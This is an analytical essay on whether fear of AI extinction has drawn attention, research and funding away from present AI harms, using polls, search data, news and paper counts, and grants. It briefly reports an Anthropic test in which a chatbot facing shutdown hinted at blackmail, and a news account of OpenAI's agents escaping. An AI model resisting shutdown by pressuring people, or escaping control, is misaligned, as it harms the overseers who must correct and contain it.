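YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports that the share of Britons who see robots or AI as a likely cause of human extinction jumped after six years of tracking. YouGov had been asking Britons since 2016 to pick up to three likely causes, and at first only 5% picked robots or AI. But because the question covers only causes of extinction, people may have picked AI instead of nuclear war or pandemics, and their answers can't show whether they cared less about biased algorithms.

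American worry about extinction was already high in April 2023 and then faded. On 3 April, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI might end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov found 43% on 20 November, after Hinton's warning and the extinction statement. By late 2024 the figure was 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* The first poll came after the pause letter and the *Time* article, so worry may already have risen by then. The question is also ambiguous, because someone who finds extinction horrifying but very unlikely could honestly give almost any answer.

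Fear of job losses did not recover as fear of extinction faded, as it should have if fear of extinction had been pushing it out. According to Gallup (2026), the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years slipped from 75% to 73% in 2025 and reached 79% only in 2026.

Google searches allow a closer look. Searches for extinction and for present harm might rise together simply because people were looking up everything to do with AI. A statistical model fitted to search data from January 2022 onwards tries to allow for this. Let *X* be interest in existential risk, *A* interest in AI generally, and *Y* interest in a topic such as the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased software. The model assumes that *A* affects both *X* and *Y*, and that *X* also affects *Y*. In simple form:

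*Y* = *βX* + *γA* + *u*

Here *u* stands for everything else that affects *Y*, and *β* is the disputed effect. The model effectively compares times when public interest in AI was the same but interest in extinction differed. This comparison works only if nothing in *u* also affects *X*.

The table shows seven of the 14 estimates. They are in standard deviations, which measure how much searches for a topic usually vary. A rise of 0.3 would take a topic from its 50th percentile to its 62nd. The last column compares searches after the surge with searches between ChatGPT's launch and the surge.

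| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in existential risk | 95% interval | Change after the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 | −0.1 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 | +0.3 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 | +0.5 |
| Meredith Whittaker | +0.1 | −0.06 to +0.35 | +0.6 |
| AI Now Institute | 0.0 | −0.13 to +0.29 | +0.9 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
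| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |

For ten of the 14 topics, the effect can't be distinguished from zero. Searches for 11 of the 14 rose after the surge, so interest did not generally fall. The results for copyright and AI ethics fit the distraction hypothesis better. Searches for both rose sharply, but the model implies that they would have risen further without the talk of extinction. Copyright is a weak example because most searches for it probably have nothing to do with AI.

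The two clear gains in attention were for a critic and a campaign group, while the two clear losses were for topics. This may be because journalists who cover an extinction warning often ask someone who disagrees with it for comment. That would make critics better known without leading readers to the harms those critics describe.

The analyst who built the model works in AI governance, closer to the catastrophe camp, and calls this weak evidence because the model surely leaves out other causes. For instance, a Senate hearing on both extinction and copyright would raise searches for both, and this would appear in the model as an effect of one on the other. As a check, the analyst also estimated the effect on searches for people who warn about catastrophe. It was +0.3 for Stuart Russell, +0.1 for Yudkowsky, and −0.1 for the safety researcher Paul Christiano. The estimated effect of extinction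 talk was larger for Bender than for Yudkowsky, which suggests the model is probably too crude for its smaller estimates to be reliable.

Other evidence from 2023 supports the same conclusion as the search levels. Critics of AI gained Twitter followers at least as fast during and after the surge as before it, and Bender, Whittaker and Narayanan had sudden jumps. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, after giving it $0.57 million over five years in 2021. In November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harm, with no timetable. Grants take months to arrange, so these may partly reflect decisions made before the surge.

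Politicians also kept working on present harm. Biden issued his executive order, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights. The exception was the AI Safety Summit that Britain held that November, where three of the four round tables on risk dealt with catastrophe and one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers argued that national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to deal with present harm. That division of work is reasonable, but it gave present harm less space than catastrophe at a very prominent event.

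Environmental politics offers a parallel. Burning fuel causes both climate change and air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, so climate campaigns could have distracted from a more immediate problem. Over three decades of growing worry about the climate, the share of deaths from air pollution fell in richer countries but not in the poorest. It might have fallen faster everywhere without the climate campaigns, so the parallel shows only that concern about a distant danger need not stop progress on a nearer one. The parallel is also limited because most environmentalists believe in both dangers, which is not true of AI campaigners.

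### What the news was about

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles that news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to summarise the negative effects of AI that each article mentioned and sort them into categories. The model identified such effects in 16,312 articles.

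About half of those articles (50.6%) mentioned risks to society, mainly economic harm (25.3%) and deception or manipulation (18.5%). A third (32.9%) mentioned legal and rights-related risks, including privacy (13.6%) and discrimination (13.0%). Existential risks, meaning extinction or loss of control, appeared in 7.2% and environmental risks in 1.9%. Discrimination therefore appeared in nearly twice as many articles as existential risks, even though the period included the 2023 surge.

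These figures count every article equally, so a front-page story on extinction counts as much as a few lines about a chatbot on an inside page. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls, so the figures probably omit much of the coverage in subscription newspapers. In a check against 1,060 summaries labelled by people, GPT-4o put 14.6% into plainly irrelevant categories. Errors on that scale matter most for the smallest categories, such as existential and environmental risk.

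*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), their second study, covers 12,385 articles from six countries and sorts them much more accurately than the first. In the American articles, "discrimination and toxicity" (20.2%) and "AI system safety, failures and limitations" (20.0%) were almost equally common. The safety category includes both human extinction and chatbots with weak safeguards, so these similar shares don't show that the two concerns received equal coverage. Left-leaning outlets wrote more about the safeguards, and right-leaning outlets wrote more about extinction.

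The discrimination category is just as mixed. Right-leaning American outlets mentioned discrimination more often than left-leaning ones (in 36.1% of articles, against 24.9%), but often to complain that chatbots were biased against conservatives. Examples from left-leaning outlets included a heavily pregnant woman whom police arrested because of a false face match. A rise in coverage of "AI bias" might therefore do little to help someone like Robert Dillon.

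Both studies average their results over almost three years of news. A 7.2% share for existential risk could mean a steady, low level of coverage, or 20% in the spring of 2023 and very little afterwards. Monthly counts of each kind of story would show which pattern occurred, and whether stories about discrimination fell in number or only as a share of a larger total.

### A resignation that everyone heard about

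Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 produced a much larger surge. Coxon was a 27-year-old who had also worked at OpenAI and had hardly any following online, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. He wrote that his former colleagues at both companies believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within days, the heads of rival AI companies agreed that development should slow down. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed news of the calls for a slowdown (The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*).

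Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before without much effect. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that the Hugging Face break-in and AI's recent successes in mathematics had since made people more receptive to such warnings. The publicity was also well organised. The *Wall Street Journal* had an exclusive story ready, and on the same day another former OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast. Lambert suspects that Coxon told advocacy groups in advance but doubts that anybody expected such a response.

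Some sceptics of extinction warnings see the episode as proof that the media reward the wrong stories. They say coverage of the summer's break-ins was orders of magnitude smaller than coverage of the resignation, even though the break-ins had happened and extinction was a prediction. Public awareness is consistent with a gap in coverage, since most participants in Engagious' focus groups that August had not heard of the Hugging Face incident. But a few focus groups can't be compared closely with a national poll, and people tend to exaggerate how much news they follow. Confirming that the gap was "orders of magnitude" would require counting the articles.

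Even if the claim is right, talk of extinction did not push the break-ins out of the news, because their weak coverage came weeks before Coxon resigned. Computer intrusions are common, and this one had not hurt any ordinary person that anyone could name. The resignation probably brought the break-ins more attention, since reporters then used them to explain what Coxon feared. For example, the Reuters story about the poll describes how OpenAI's agents escaped just before discussing the researchers who had quit. Talk of extinction may not bring similar attention to a false arrest or a biased hiring program, since these do little to explain a fear of extinction.

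### Polls before and after September

Nobody seems to have published counts of articles or searches from September 2026 that separate the two concerns, so polls are the best guide to whether worry about present harm changed. A good comparison requires pollsters to have asked the same question before and after the resignation, and few did.

Quinnipiac's polls are the most useful. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a poll of 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March. A second Quinnipiac report, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, repeats one of its main questions. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) adds what voters told Quinnipiac that month about data centres. The closest match on the pace of development is between an Economist/YouGov poll of 9 to 11 May (YouGov (2026)) and an AP-NORC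 poll in October (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)).

| View | Before the resignation | After it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March) | 53% (September) | Quinnipiac University, Quinnipiac University |
| AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August) | 39% (September) | The Straits Times |
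| AI is developing too fast | 71% (May) | 64% (October) | YouGov, Los Angeles Times |
| Opposed to an AI data centre in the local community | 65% of adults (March) | Nearly 75% of voters (September) | Quinnipiac University, WSHU |

General opinion of AI barely changed. A difference of two or three points between polls of this size can easily be chance, and the apparent fall in the third row probably comes from comparing results from two different pollsters. Many people had made up their minds before September. In August, about half of Americans were already more concerned than excited about AI (McClain and Park, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, Pew Research Center, 2026).

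Opposition to data centres did grow, but it was already growing before the resignation. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) found that 61% of Americans opposed having one nearby in June and July, up 12 points in four months, while broader views of AI stayed the same. The Quinnipiac figures also compare all adults with voters only. In a New York Times/Siena poll from early September, likely voters opposed building data centres anywhere in the country by 61% to 34% (TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026)). ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of adults opposed this in October. Worry about AI's environmental impact had also risen over the previous year (PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and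 Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026)).

Worry about jobs had also risen before the resignation. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. It seems to have stayed high afterwards, as 65% in the ABC poll saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs.

Attention to bias and children's safety is harder to track. In March, YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found 84% of Americans concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, 83% about privacy, 79% about children's development and 76% about government surveillance. Only 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. No later poll seems to have repeated those questions, and ABC's report does not include algorithmic discrimination among its risks. Pollsters' choice of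 topics is also a sign of attention. Quinnipiac's March release covered jobs, political ads and military surveillance without mentioning extinction, while its September release put human survival in the headline.

Polls on extinction itself gave very different results that autumn:

- 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac, September);
- 37% thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity or posed a significant risk of doing so, and another 26% saw a moderate risk (Politico/Public First, 13 to 15 September, in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026));
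- 33% saw a high risk of human extinction (ABC, October).

In October 2025, well before Coxon became widely known, 53% of Americans told YouGov it was somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity" (Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025)). Because the questions differ, the 20-point gaps between this figure and the 73% and 33% figures don't show that fear rose or fell over the year.

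YouGov has tracked one concern, that AI will end humanity, over a longer period. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44% (YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*). The two readings are three years apart, so they can't show how much of the rise among liberals came from Coxon's warning.

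The split between the parties allows a rough test of the distraction hypothesis. If fear of extinction pushed out other worries about AI, the party that feared extinction more should worry less about present harm. In the ABC poll, Democrats worried more about both: 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, while 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk of greater economic inequality. Democrats were also more likely to oppose local data centres, by 85% to 55%. Party loyalty could explain this pattern even if neither worry increases the other, because Trump has backed fast development and called the warnings a hoax.

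Most people still worry more about harm that people do with AI than harm that AI does by itself. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same order from a poll of 2,051 adults on 16 to 18 September. These two fears don't quite match the division between present harm and catastrophe, since a person could use AI to make a weapon that kills millions. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

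Worry about present harm therefore seems to have held steady or risen wherever anyone measured it. The share of AI news about present harm almost certainly fell for some weeks because so much of the coverage was about extinction, but nobody has measured by how much.

None of this shows what the resignation caused, because in the same few weeks the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown and midterm candidates argued about data centres. To isolate the effect of Coxon's warning, a researcher would need a group of similar people who lived through that September without hearing it. But 69% of the country followed the story, and the people who missed it probably differ in other ways, such as caring less about politics.

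Talk of extinction could also be crowding out opposition to local data centres even while that opposition rises. Opposition grew by three points a month from spring to summer. If it would have kept growing at that rate, but talk of extinction slowed it to one point a month, every poll would still show a new high.

### Half a percent of the public

Americans report high concern about AI, but few consider it the country's most important problem. When Gallup asks them to name that problem, about half a percent say AI or advancing technology, which would be five people in a poll of 1,000. If all five switched from worrying about a data centre to worrying about extinction, the published figure would stay the same, so polls of this kind can't show whether one AI concern is displacing the other.

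AI looks far more important when polls ask other questions. In June, just over a third of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration (GZERO Media, 2026). In a September poll, 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority, more than double the share in December but still far below the share who named the cost of living (Boudreau, 2026, *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*). Results will be higher when people can choose several concerns than when they must name only one.

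The number of people who name AI in the poll has doubled since December, so present harm could have lost half its share of people's concern about AI and still concern as many people as before. This is only a rough guide, since the poll doesn't measure how much thought people give to AI. The fights over data centres probably also produced some of the growth, which would mean that present harm was adding to the attention AI gets as well as drawing on it.

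### Attention for sale

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that campaigners on catastrophe pay people who already have large online audiences. Videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 drew just over 8,000 views in total, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science show *SciShow* drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year, which is nearly three times the yearly value of Ford's 2023 grant to the Algorithmic Justice League.

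This could hurt campaigns on present harm if viewers spend a fixed amount of time on videos about AI. But without the sponsorship, a science show's viewers would probably have watched an episode on another subject, so much of the lost attention may come from topics like chemistry or space. Some of the money also pays for videos about present harm. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for online creators in Berkeley, requires 60% of their output to cover AI's effects on society, and they can meet this requirement with content about either workplace automation or catastrophe. One fellow, Janet Oganah, posts mostly about AI and jobs. Her audience is largely women, many from the African diaspora, who might otherwise hear little from AI safety groups.

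The competition for views favours the most frightening version of a story. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told the fellows about his video on an Anthropic test in which a chatbot facing shutdown hinted at blackmail. The video did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views. A campaigner publicising a false arrest has no equivalent detail to use.

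Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a group that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, thinks the damage happens among policymakers. She says the money flowing to the opposing camps has polarised the field, so officials either embrace AI safety or, like the Trump administration, push back against it, while AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. She could be right even if the public worries about present harm as much as ever, because officials can neglect a problem that most voters care about if few base their vote on it.

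## Where have AI researchers and funders put their effort?

The money that Hickok blames for polarising the field doesn't only fund videos. It also pays researchers, who advise officials on new laws and whose papers campaigners use as evidence. If concern about catastrophe has drawn effort away from present harm, researchers should be writing fewer papers on discrimination or surveillance than they otherwise would, and funders should be making fewer grants for such work. Three studies have counted the papers, and funders' announcements give a rough picture of the grants.

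### Safety papers overtake ethics papers

Silva and Oduro (2026) made the largest count of papers, in *Whose Safety?*, to find out whether the growth of AI safety had brought more research on racism against Black people. They collected 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted for their main programmes between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing in general. The other three specialise in ethics and society and account for only 2.5% of the papers.

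A language model read each paper's title and abstract and put the paper in one of four classes. Ethics covered harm that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination or loss of privacy. Safety covered work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. The third class was research on the reliability of narrower systems, and the fourth was everything else. The model put doubtful cases in ethics or safety. A newer version of the model then reread the 8,374 papers in those two classes and dropped any that mentioned the concern only in passing, which left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

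Silva and Oduro checked the labels by giving samples of the papers to another company's model. The two models agreed on 98% of papers about whether to keep them in the first round, and on 85% about whether the concern was central. The second result is moderate, because most papers passed that test and the models would often have agreed by chance. One of the two researchers then judged the 131 cases where the models disagreed on a label, and sided with the study's model in 96. Nobody checked the papers on which the models agreed, so shared mistakes would have gone unnoticed.

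| | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9 times |
| Ethics papers | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) | 3.8 times |
| Safety papers | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) | 38 times |

Safety papers outnumbered ethics papers for the first time in 2025. Nearly all the growth in safety papers came after 2023, when there were only 160. Silva and Oduro write that AI safety is "overshadowing AI ethics", which is fair in relative terms, but ethics research didn't shrink. Ethics papers stayed at about 5% to 7% of the total throughout, while the conferences nearly tripled in size.

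Ethics papers fell from 90% of the two fields' combined total in 2020 to 49% in 2025, but their number grew. The combined total had to grow by a factor of about 1.9 to keep the number of ethics papers steady, and it grew by a factor of seven.

At the seven general conferences, where most machine learning researchers publish, the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2% in 2025, while safety reached 6.4%. The ethics share was still slightly above its average for 2020 to 2024, which Silva and Oduro's totals imply was 4.1%, so the fall must have been from a peak during those years.

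Research on ethics could still have grown faster if safety had not become fashionable. The two fields seem unlikely to compete for conference space, since a conference that triples its programme can accept a paper on jailbreaks (tricks that get a chatbot to break its rules) without rejecting one on discrimination. Competition for researchers is more plausible, but counts of papers can't show what safety researchers would have studied instead.

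### How little of it is about catastrophe

The subjects of the safety papers make their growth weaker evidence of a shift toward catastrophic risk. Of the 2,182 papers, 72% are about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model (761 papers); red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses (422); or training models to behave as intended (398). Only 28 are mainly about the subjects closest to the public warnings, which are deceptive or scheming models, tests for dangerous capabilities, ways to keep control of a model that works against its operators, and biological weapons. Silva and Oduro call this surprising.

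The figure of 28 probably understates research on catastrophe. Each paper is counted under only one main subject, and some people work on interpretability because they hope to detect deceptive models. Adding research on how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, and abstract theory about how artificial agents behave, brings the number to 178, or 8% of safety papers. The field also publishes much of its newest work outside conferences, as preprints and blog posts, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to collect papers from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

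Even so, most of the safety work at these conferences addressed problems that chatbots already have. In 2020, more than half of the safety papers were about understanding models. By 2025 there were far more safety papers, and 60% of them were about attacking, testing or restraining models, work that is useful to any company that sells a chatbot. Few of the new papers are about extinction, which weakens the complaint that research on extinction has displaced research on discrimination.

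The papers on ethics don't closely match the concerns of the present-harm campaign either. Only 27 of the 4,226 are mainly about surveillance and policing, so the kind of software that led to Robert Dillon's arrest gets about as little attention at these conferences as scheming AI does. Some research on face recognition is probably among the 205 papers on systems that work worse for some groups than for others. Privacy accounts for 949 papers, and at the biggest machine-learning conferences it makes up almost half of all research on ethics. Much of the privacy research is presumably mathematics for training a model without exposing personal data, a subject protesters seldom raise.

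Silva and Oduro make a stronger criticism about whom the safety papers mention. Only 246 of them (11%) refer to any harm that AI does to people or social groups, against 78% of ethics papers. Eight safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. The counting rule partly explains the 11%. It excluded papers that mentioned only catastrophic risk or "harmful content" in general, so an abstract about preventing human extinction would count as mentioning no harm to people.

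The 11% share also held steady as the field grew, so the number of such papers rose from about 17 in the first three years to about 229 in the last three. Research on racial harm grew too, from 17 ethics papers in 2020 to 69 in 2025, at about the same pace as other ethics research. More than half of this research appeared at the three small ethics conferences. The rapid growth of safety research did not reduce research on racial harm, but it added almost nothing to it apart from the few safety abstracts that mention race.

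### Moving the boundary

Safety led ethics by 69 papers in 2025, so a small change in definition could reverse their order. Silva and Oduro count interpretability as safety if it gives general insight into how models reason, even if the research uses toy models. Without interpretability and the related work on monitoring, the number of safety papers would fall from 1,282 to about 865, well below the number of ethics papers. Silva and Oduro also count most privacy research as ethics. Excluding only that research would remove about a fifth of the ethics papers and make safety's lead much larger.

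In an earlier study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller drew the boundary quite differently, treating safety as a broad engineering subject that includes making any AI system robust and explainable. Silva and Oduro's collection included 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled safety. Silva and Oduro gave the same label to only 27.3% of them and put most of the others under reliability or general machine learning. The two teams agreed on 81.1% of the ethics papers.

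Under the broad definition, the two fields were about the same size over the whole period, with 2,874 papers on safety alone and 2,959 on ethics alone. Silva and Oduro chose the narrow definition because AI companies use something similar to decide which dangers require them to act, which is a good reason when studying the companies' priorities. Neither definition is ideal for testing the distraction hypothesis, since both mix research on catastrophe with a great deal of ordinary engineering.

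### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller focused more on whether AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together than on the size of the two fields. They used keywords and a language model to find the 6,442 papers on safety or ethics among 102,329 from twelve conferences. They counted authors who used only one field's keywords as members of that field, and those who used both fields' keywords as mixed. They then drew a network linking every two people who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

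They report that 83.1% of collaborations are between members of the same camp. If people chose co-authors without regard to camp, the figure would be about half. Of the collaborations that involve safety researchers, 73.5% are within the safety camp, and of those that involve ethics researchers, 68.2% are within the ethics camp.

If there are only two camps, the overall figure can be higher than both of the others. Suppose safety researchers have 100 collaborations among themselves. If these are 73.5% of their total, they have another 36 with ethics researchers. If 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations are internal, they have 77 among themselves. Together, the two camps have 177 internal collaborations out of 213, or 83.1%.

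This calculation has no category for mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network. Roytburg and Miller presumably left them out or assigned each to a side. Either way, the 83.1% figure makes the split look cleaner than it is in the data. However, a single keyword from the other field was enough to classify an author as mixed, so many of the 2,328 mixed authors may have had little to do with that field.

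Some of the separation comes from the method itself. Writing a safety paper together moves both coauthors towards the label "safety", and two people whose only papers in the collection are ones they wrote together will always be placed in the same camp. Roytburg and Miller compared the network with one whose labels were randomly shuffled, but that comparison doesn't remove this effect.

Roytburg and Miller also write in their abstract that 5% of papers supply more than 85% of the links between the camps, so the connection depends on very few people. In their detailed results, the 5% are authors, not papers, and these best-connected authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the camps. When they shuffled the camp labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most scientific networks depend on a few prolific authors, and the dependence here is barely greater than chance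 would produce.

A better sign of separation is the share of pairs with one member in each camp who are connected within five co-authorship steps. That share is 16.9%, compared with 21.5% when the camp labels are random. The gap is real but modest for two fields that the abstract describes as deeply insular.

### Four ways to treat the other field

People who never write together may still read and respond to each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh built their collection from 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. They used a language model to score papers from 1 to 4 on how much they engaged with the other field, and again on how much they combined the two fields' ideas. Treating 3 and 4 as high on each scale gives four modes of engagement, and they found 95.4% of papers disengaged.

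| Mode | Engages with the other field's positions | Combines the fields' ideas | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Yes | No | 26 | 6 |
| Disengagement | No | No | 1,691 | 1,682 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | No | Yes | 24 | 48 |
| Critical bridging | Yes | Yes | 21 | 38 |

The quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety is common in newspapers and podcasts but rare in the research literature. Only 32 papers, fewer than one in a hundred, mainly attack the other field, although ethics papers do so more than four times as often as safety papers. One of the 32 makes the distraction argument, that the focus on future existential threats obscures harm AI already does.

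Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tension between the fields, but their scores can't show whether a paper's silence is deliberate. A paper that proposes a fairer way to rank job applicants has no particular reason to discuss human extinction, yet it gets the lowest score on both scales. Almost any two specialities would probably look disengaged by this test. The scoring is also uncertain. The two researchers rated 272 papers themselves, and their ratings at first agreed only weakly to moderately with the model's. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own ratings, so the final agreement figures are not an independent check.

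AI ethics and AI safety researchers both study why AI systems are hard to explain, whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to, how systems fail when conditions differ from their training data, and how people misuse them. But they often want the answers for different reasons. For example, ethics researchers want explanations that someone refused a bank loan can use, while safety researchers want to use a model's internal workings to monitor and control it.

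Papers that bridge the two fields most often deal with moral reasoning, such as whose values a chatbot should follow. It is a subject of 31% of these papers, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. None of the bridging papers deals with robustness to attack, which one in five disengaged papers covers. Researchers in the two fields don't discuss in print whether they compete for the same engineering jobs.

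### Separate fields and shared students

The two fields can compete even if they ignore each other, but their separation makes some kinds of competition less likely, such as competition for researchers. A sociologist who interviews the workers behind AI training data was probably never going to study the inner workings of neural networks, so a boom in neural network research jobs draws few people away from research on data workers.

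Competition is more likely over people with general training in machine learning, who could work on fairer algorithms or better defences against jailbreaks. They mostly publish at general conferences, where about two-thirds of ethics papers and nearly all safety papers appear. The same students encounter both fields there and see which one is hiring.

Tracking careers would show whether researchers have moved from ethics to safety. A researcher could count how many people who published on fairness before 2023 later wrote only about safety, and compare that with how many left for unrelated subjects. Roytburg and Miller's collection has the names and dates to do this. Their mixed authors might include people who switched from ethics to safety, people who switched the other way and people who work on both. None of the three studies separates these groups, so the evidence on papers is consistent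 with many researchers leaving ethics for safety or with none doing so.

### Two sets of donors

Funding for work on catastrophe has grown even faster than the number of papers in the last two years. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is probably the largest source. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety research, security, and recruiting people into the field. The grant-maker expects the 2026 total to exceed $1 billion. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

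Individual grants have become very large. A new research organisation led by the computer scientist Geoffrey Irving is to get $160 million, and Redwood Research is to get more than $70 million over two years.

Most of this money comes from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, one of the company's founders, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They give through a foundation called Good Ventures, which has long been Coefficient's main donor. Other donors gave more than $200 million across all of Coefficient's causes in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, also funds research into whether advanced AI could threaten humanity (Observer, *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences*, 2026). Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, also lists the OpenAI Foundation and employees of the leading AI companies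 as funders. New channels keep opening for smaller donors, such as a platform that expected to distribute about $20 million in its first round (*Introducing Lightcone Commons*, 2026).

Money for work on present harm comes from older and more varied foundations. In October 2025 ten of them, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network, formed a coalition called Humanity AI. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists democracy, education, culture, work and security as the coalition's five priorities. The announcement doesn't break down the $500 million by member.

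Humanity AI plans to spend an average of $100 million a year over five years. Its members make grants separately as well as together, so much of the money won't pass through a common fund (Fast Company Middle East's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI*). Humanity AI announced the common fund's first awards in May 2026. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists ten grants of $500,000 each. The recipients include the AI Now Institute, the Center for Democracy and Technology, which works on digital civil rights, and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded. Another $3 million went to a project on giving communities a say in AI, led by Data & Society, the research institute where Oduro works.

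The coalition reserved another $10 million for an open competition, which Humanity AI (2026) launched in September. Applicants had to work on education, jobs or culture, so a group that fights false arrests would not have been eligible.

In 2026 Coefficient's budget for AI safety was therefore about ten times what Humanity AI plans to spend in an average year. But this ratio is a poor measure of the balance between the two campaigns. Most of the Coefficient grants described above pay for research, including expensive computing, rather than advocacy. Humanity AI's total covers artists' copyright and classroom software as well as discrimination. It also leaves out general funding that its members and others give to civil rights groups, which may use some of it for lawsuits like Dillon's. A fair comparison would count only the money spent on campaigning, which would require checking each grant.

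Ten foundations pledged more than $200 million for work on present harm, and Humanity AI's $500 million pledge followed two years later. The comparison is rough, and some of the same money may be in both pledges, but funding for present harm clearly rose while spending on catastrophe was rising steeply. As with the research papers, both totals grew and the share for present harm probably fell.

### Whether anyone moved money across

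The clearest funding evidence for the distraction hypothesis would be a foundation that closed a programme on algorithmic discrimination and opened one on catastrophe. None of these announcements describes such a switch, and the two groups of donors hardly overlap. Humanity AI's members are known for supporting the arts, reducing inequality and promoting fairer technology, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025). Moskovitz and Tallinn were funding work on catastrophe years before the present AI boom.

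Coefficient's other programmes grew along with its spending on AI. It raised its 2026 commitment to the charities that GiveWell recommends, which mostly fight disease in poor countries, from $175 million to $1 billion, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. Coefficient describes the increases as a single surge, driven by its expectation of more money to come. Since an extra $650 million for AI safety in one year didn't shrink Coefficient's own malaria budget, it is unlikely to have shrunk another institution's budget for civil rights.

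Since 2024, large grants for catastrophe campaigns and present-harm campaigns have probably come from largely separate donors. Where the donors are separate, the growth of catastrophe campaigning takes no money from present-harm campaigns and affects them only through spillover.

But announcements are weak evidence about withdrawn funding, since foundations rarely publicise what they have stopped supporting. American private foundations have to list their grants in their tax returns, so anyone could check whether groups working on discrimination lost a regular funder after 2023, and whether that funder then began to support work on catastrophe. Individual donors leave no such record, so a software engineer who stopped giving to a digital rights group and now gives to an AI safety laboratory would not show up in any of these figures.

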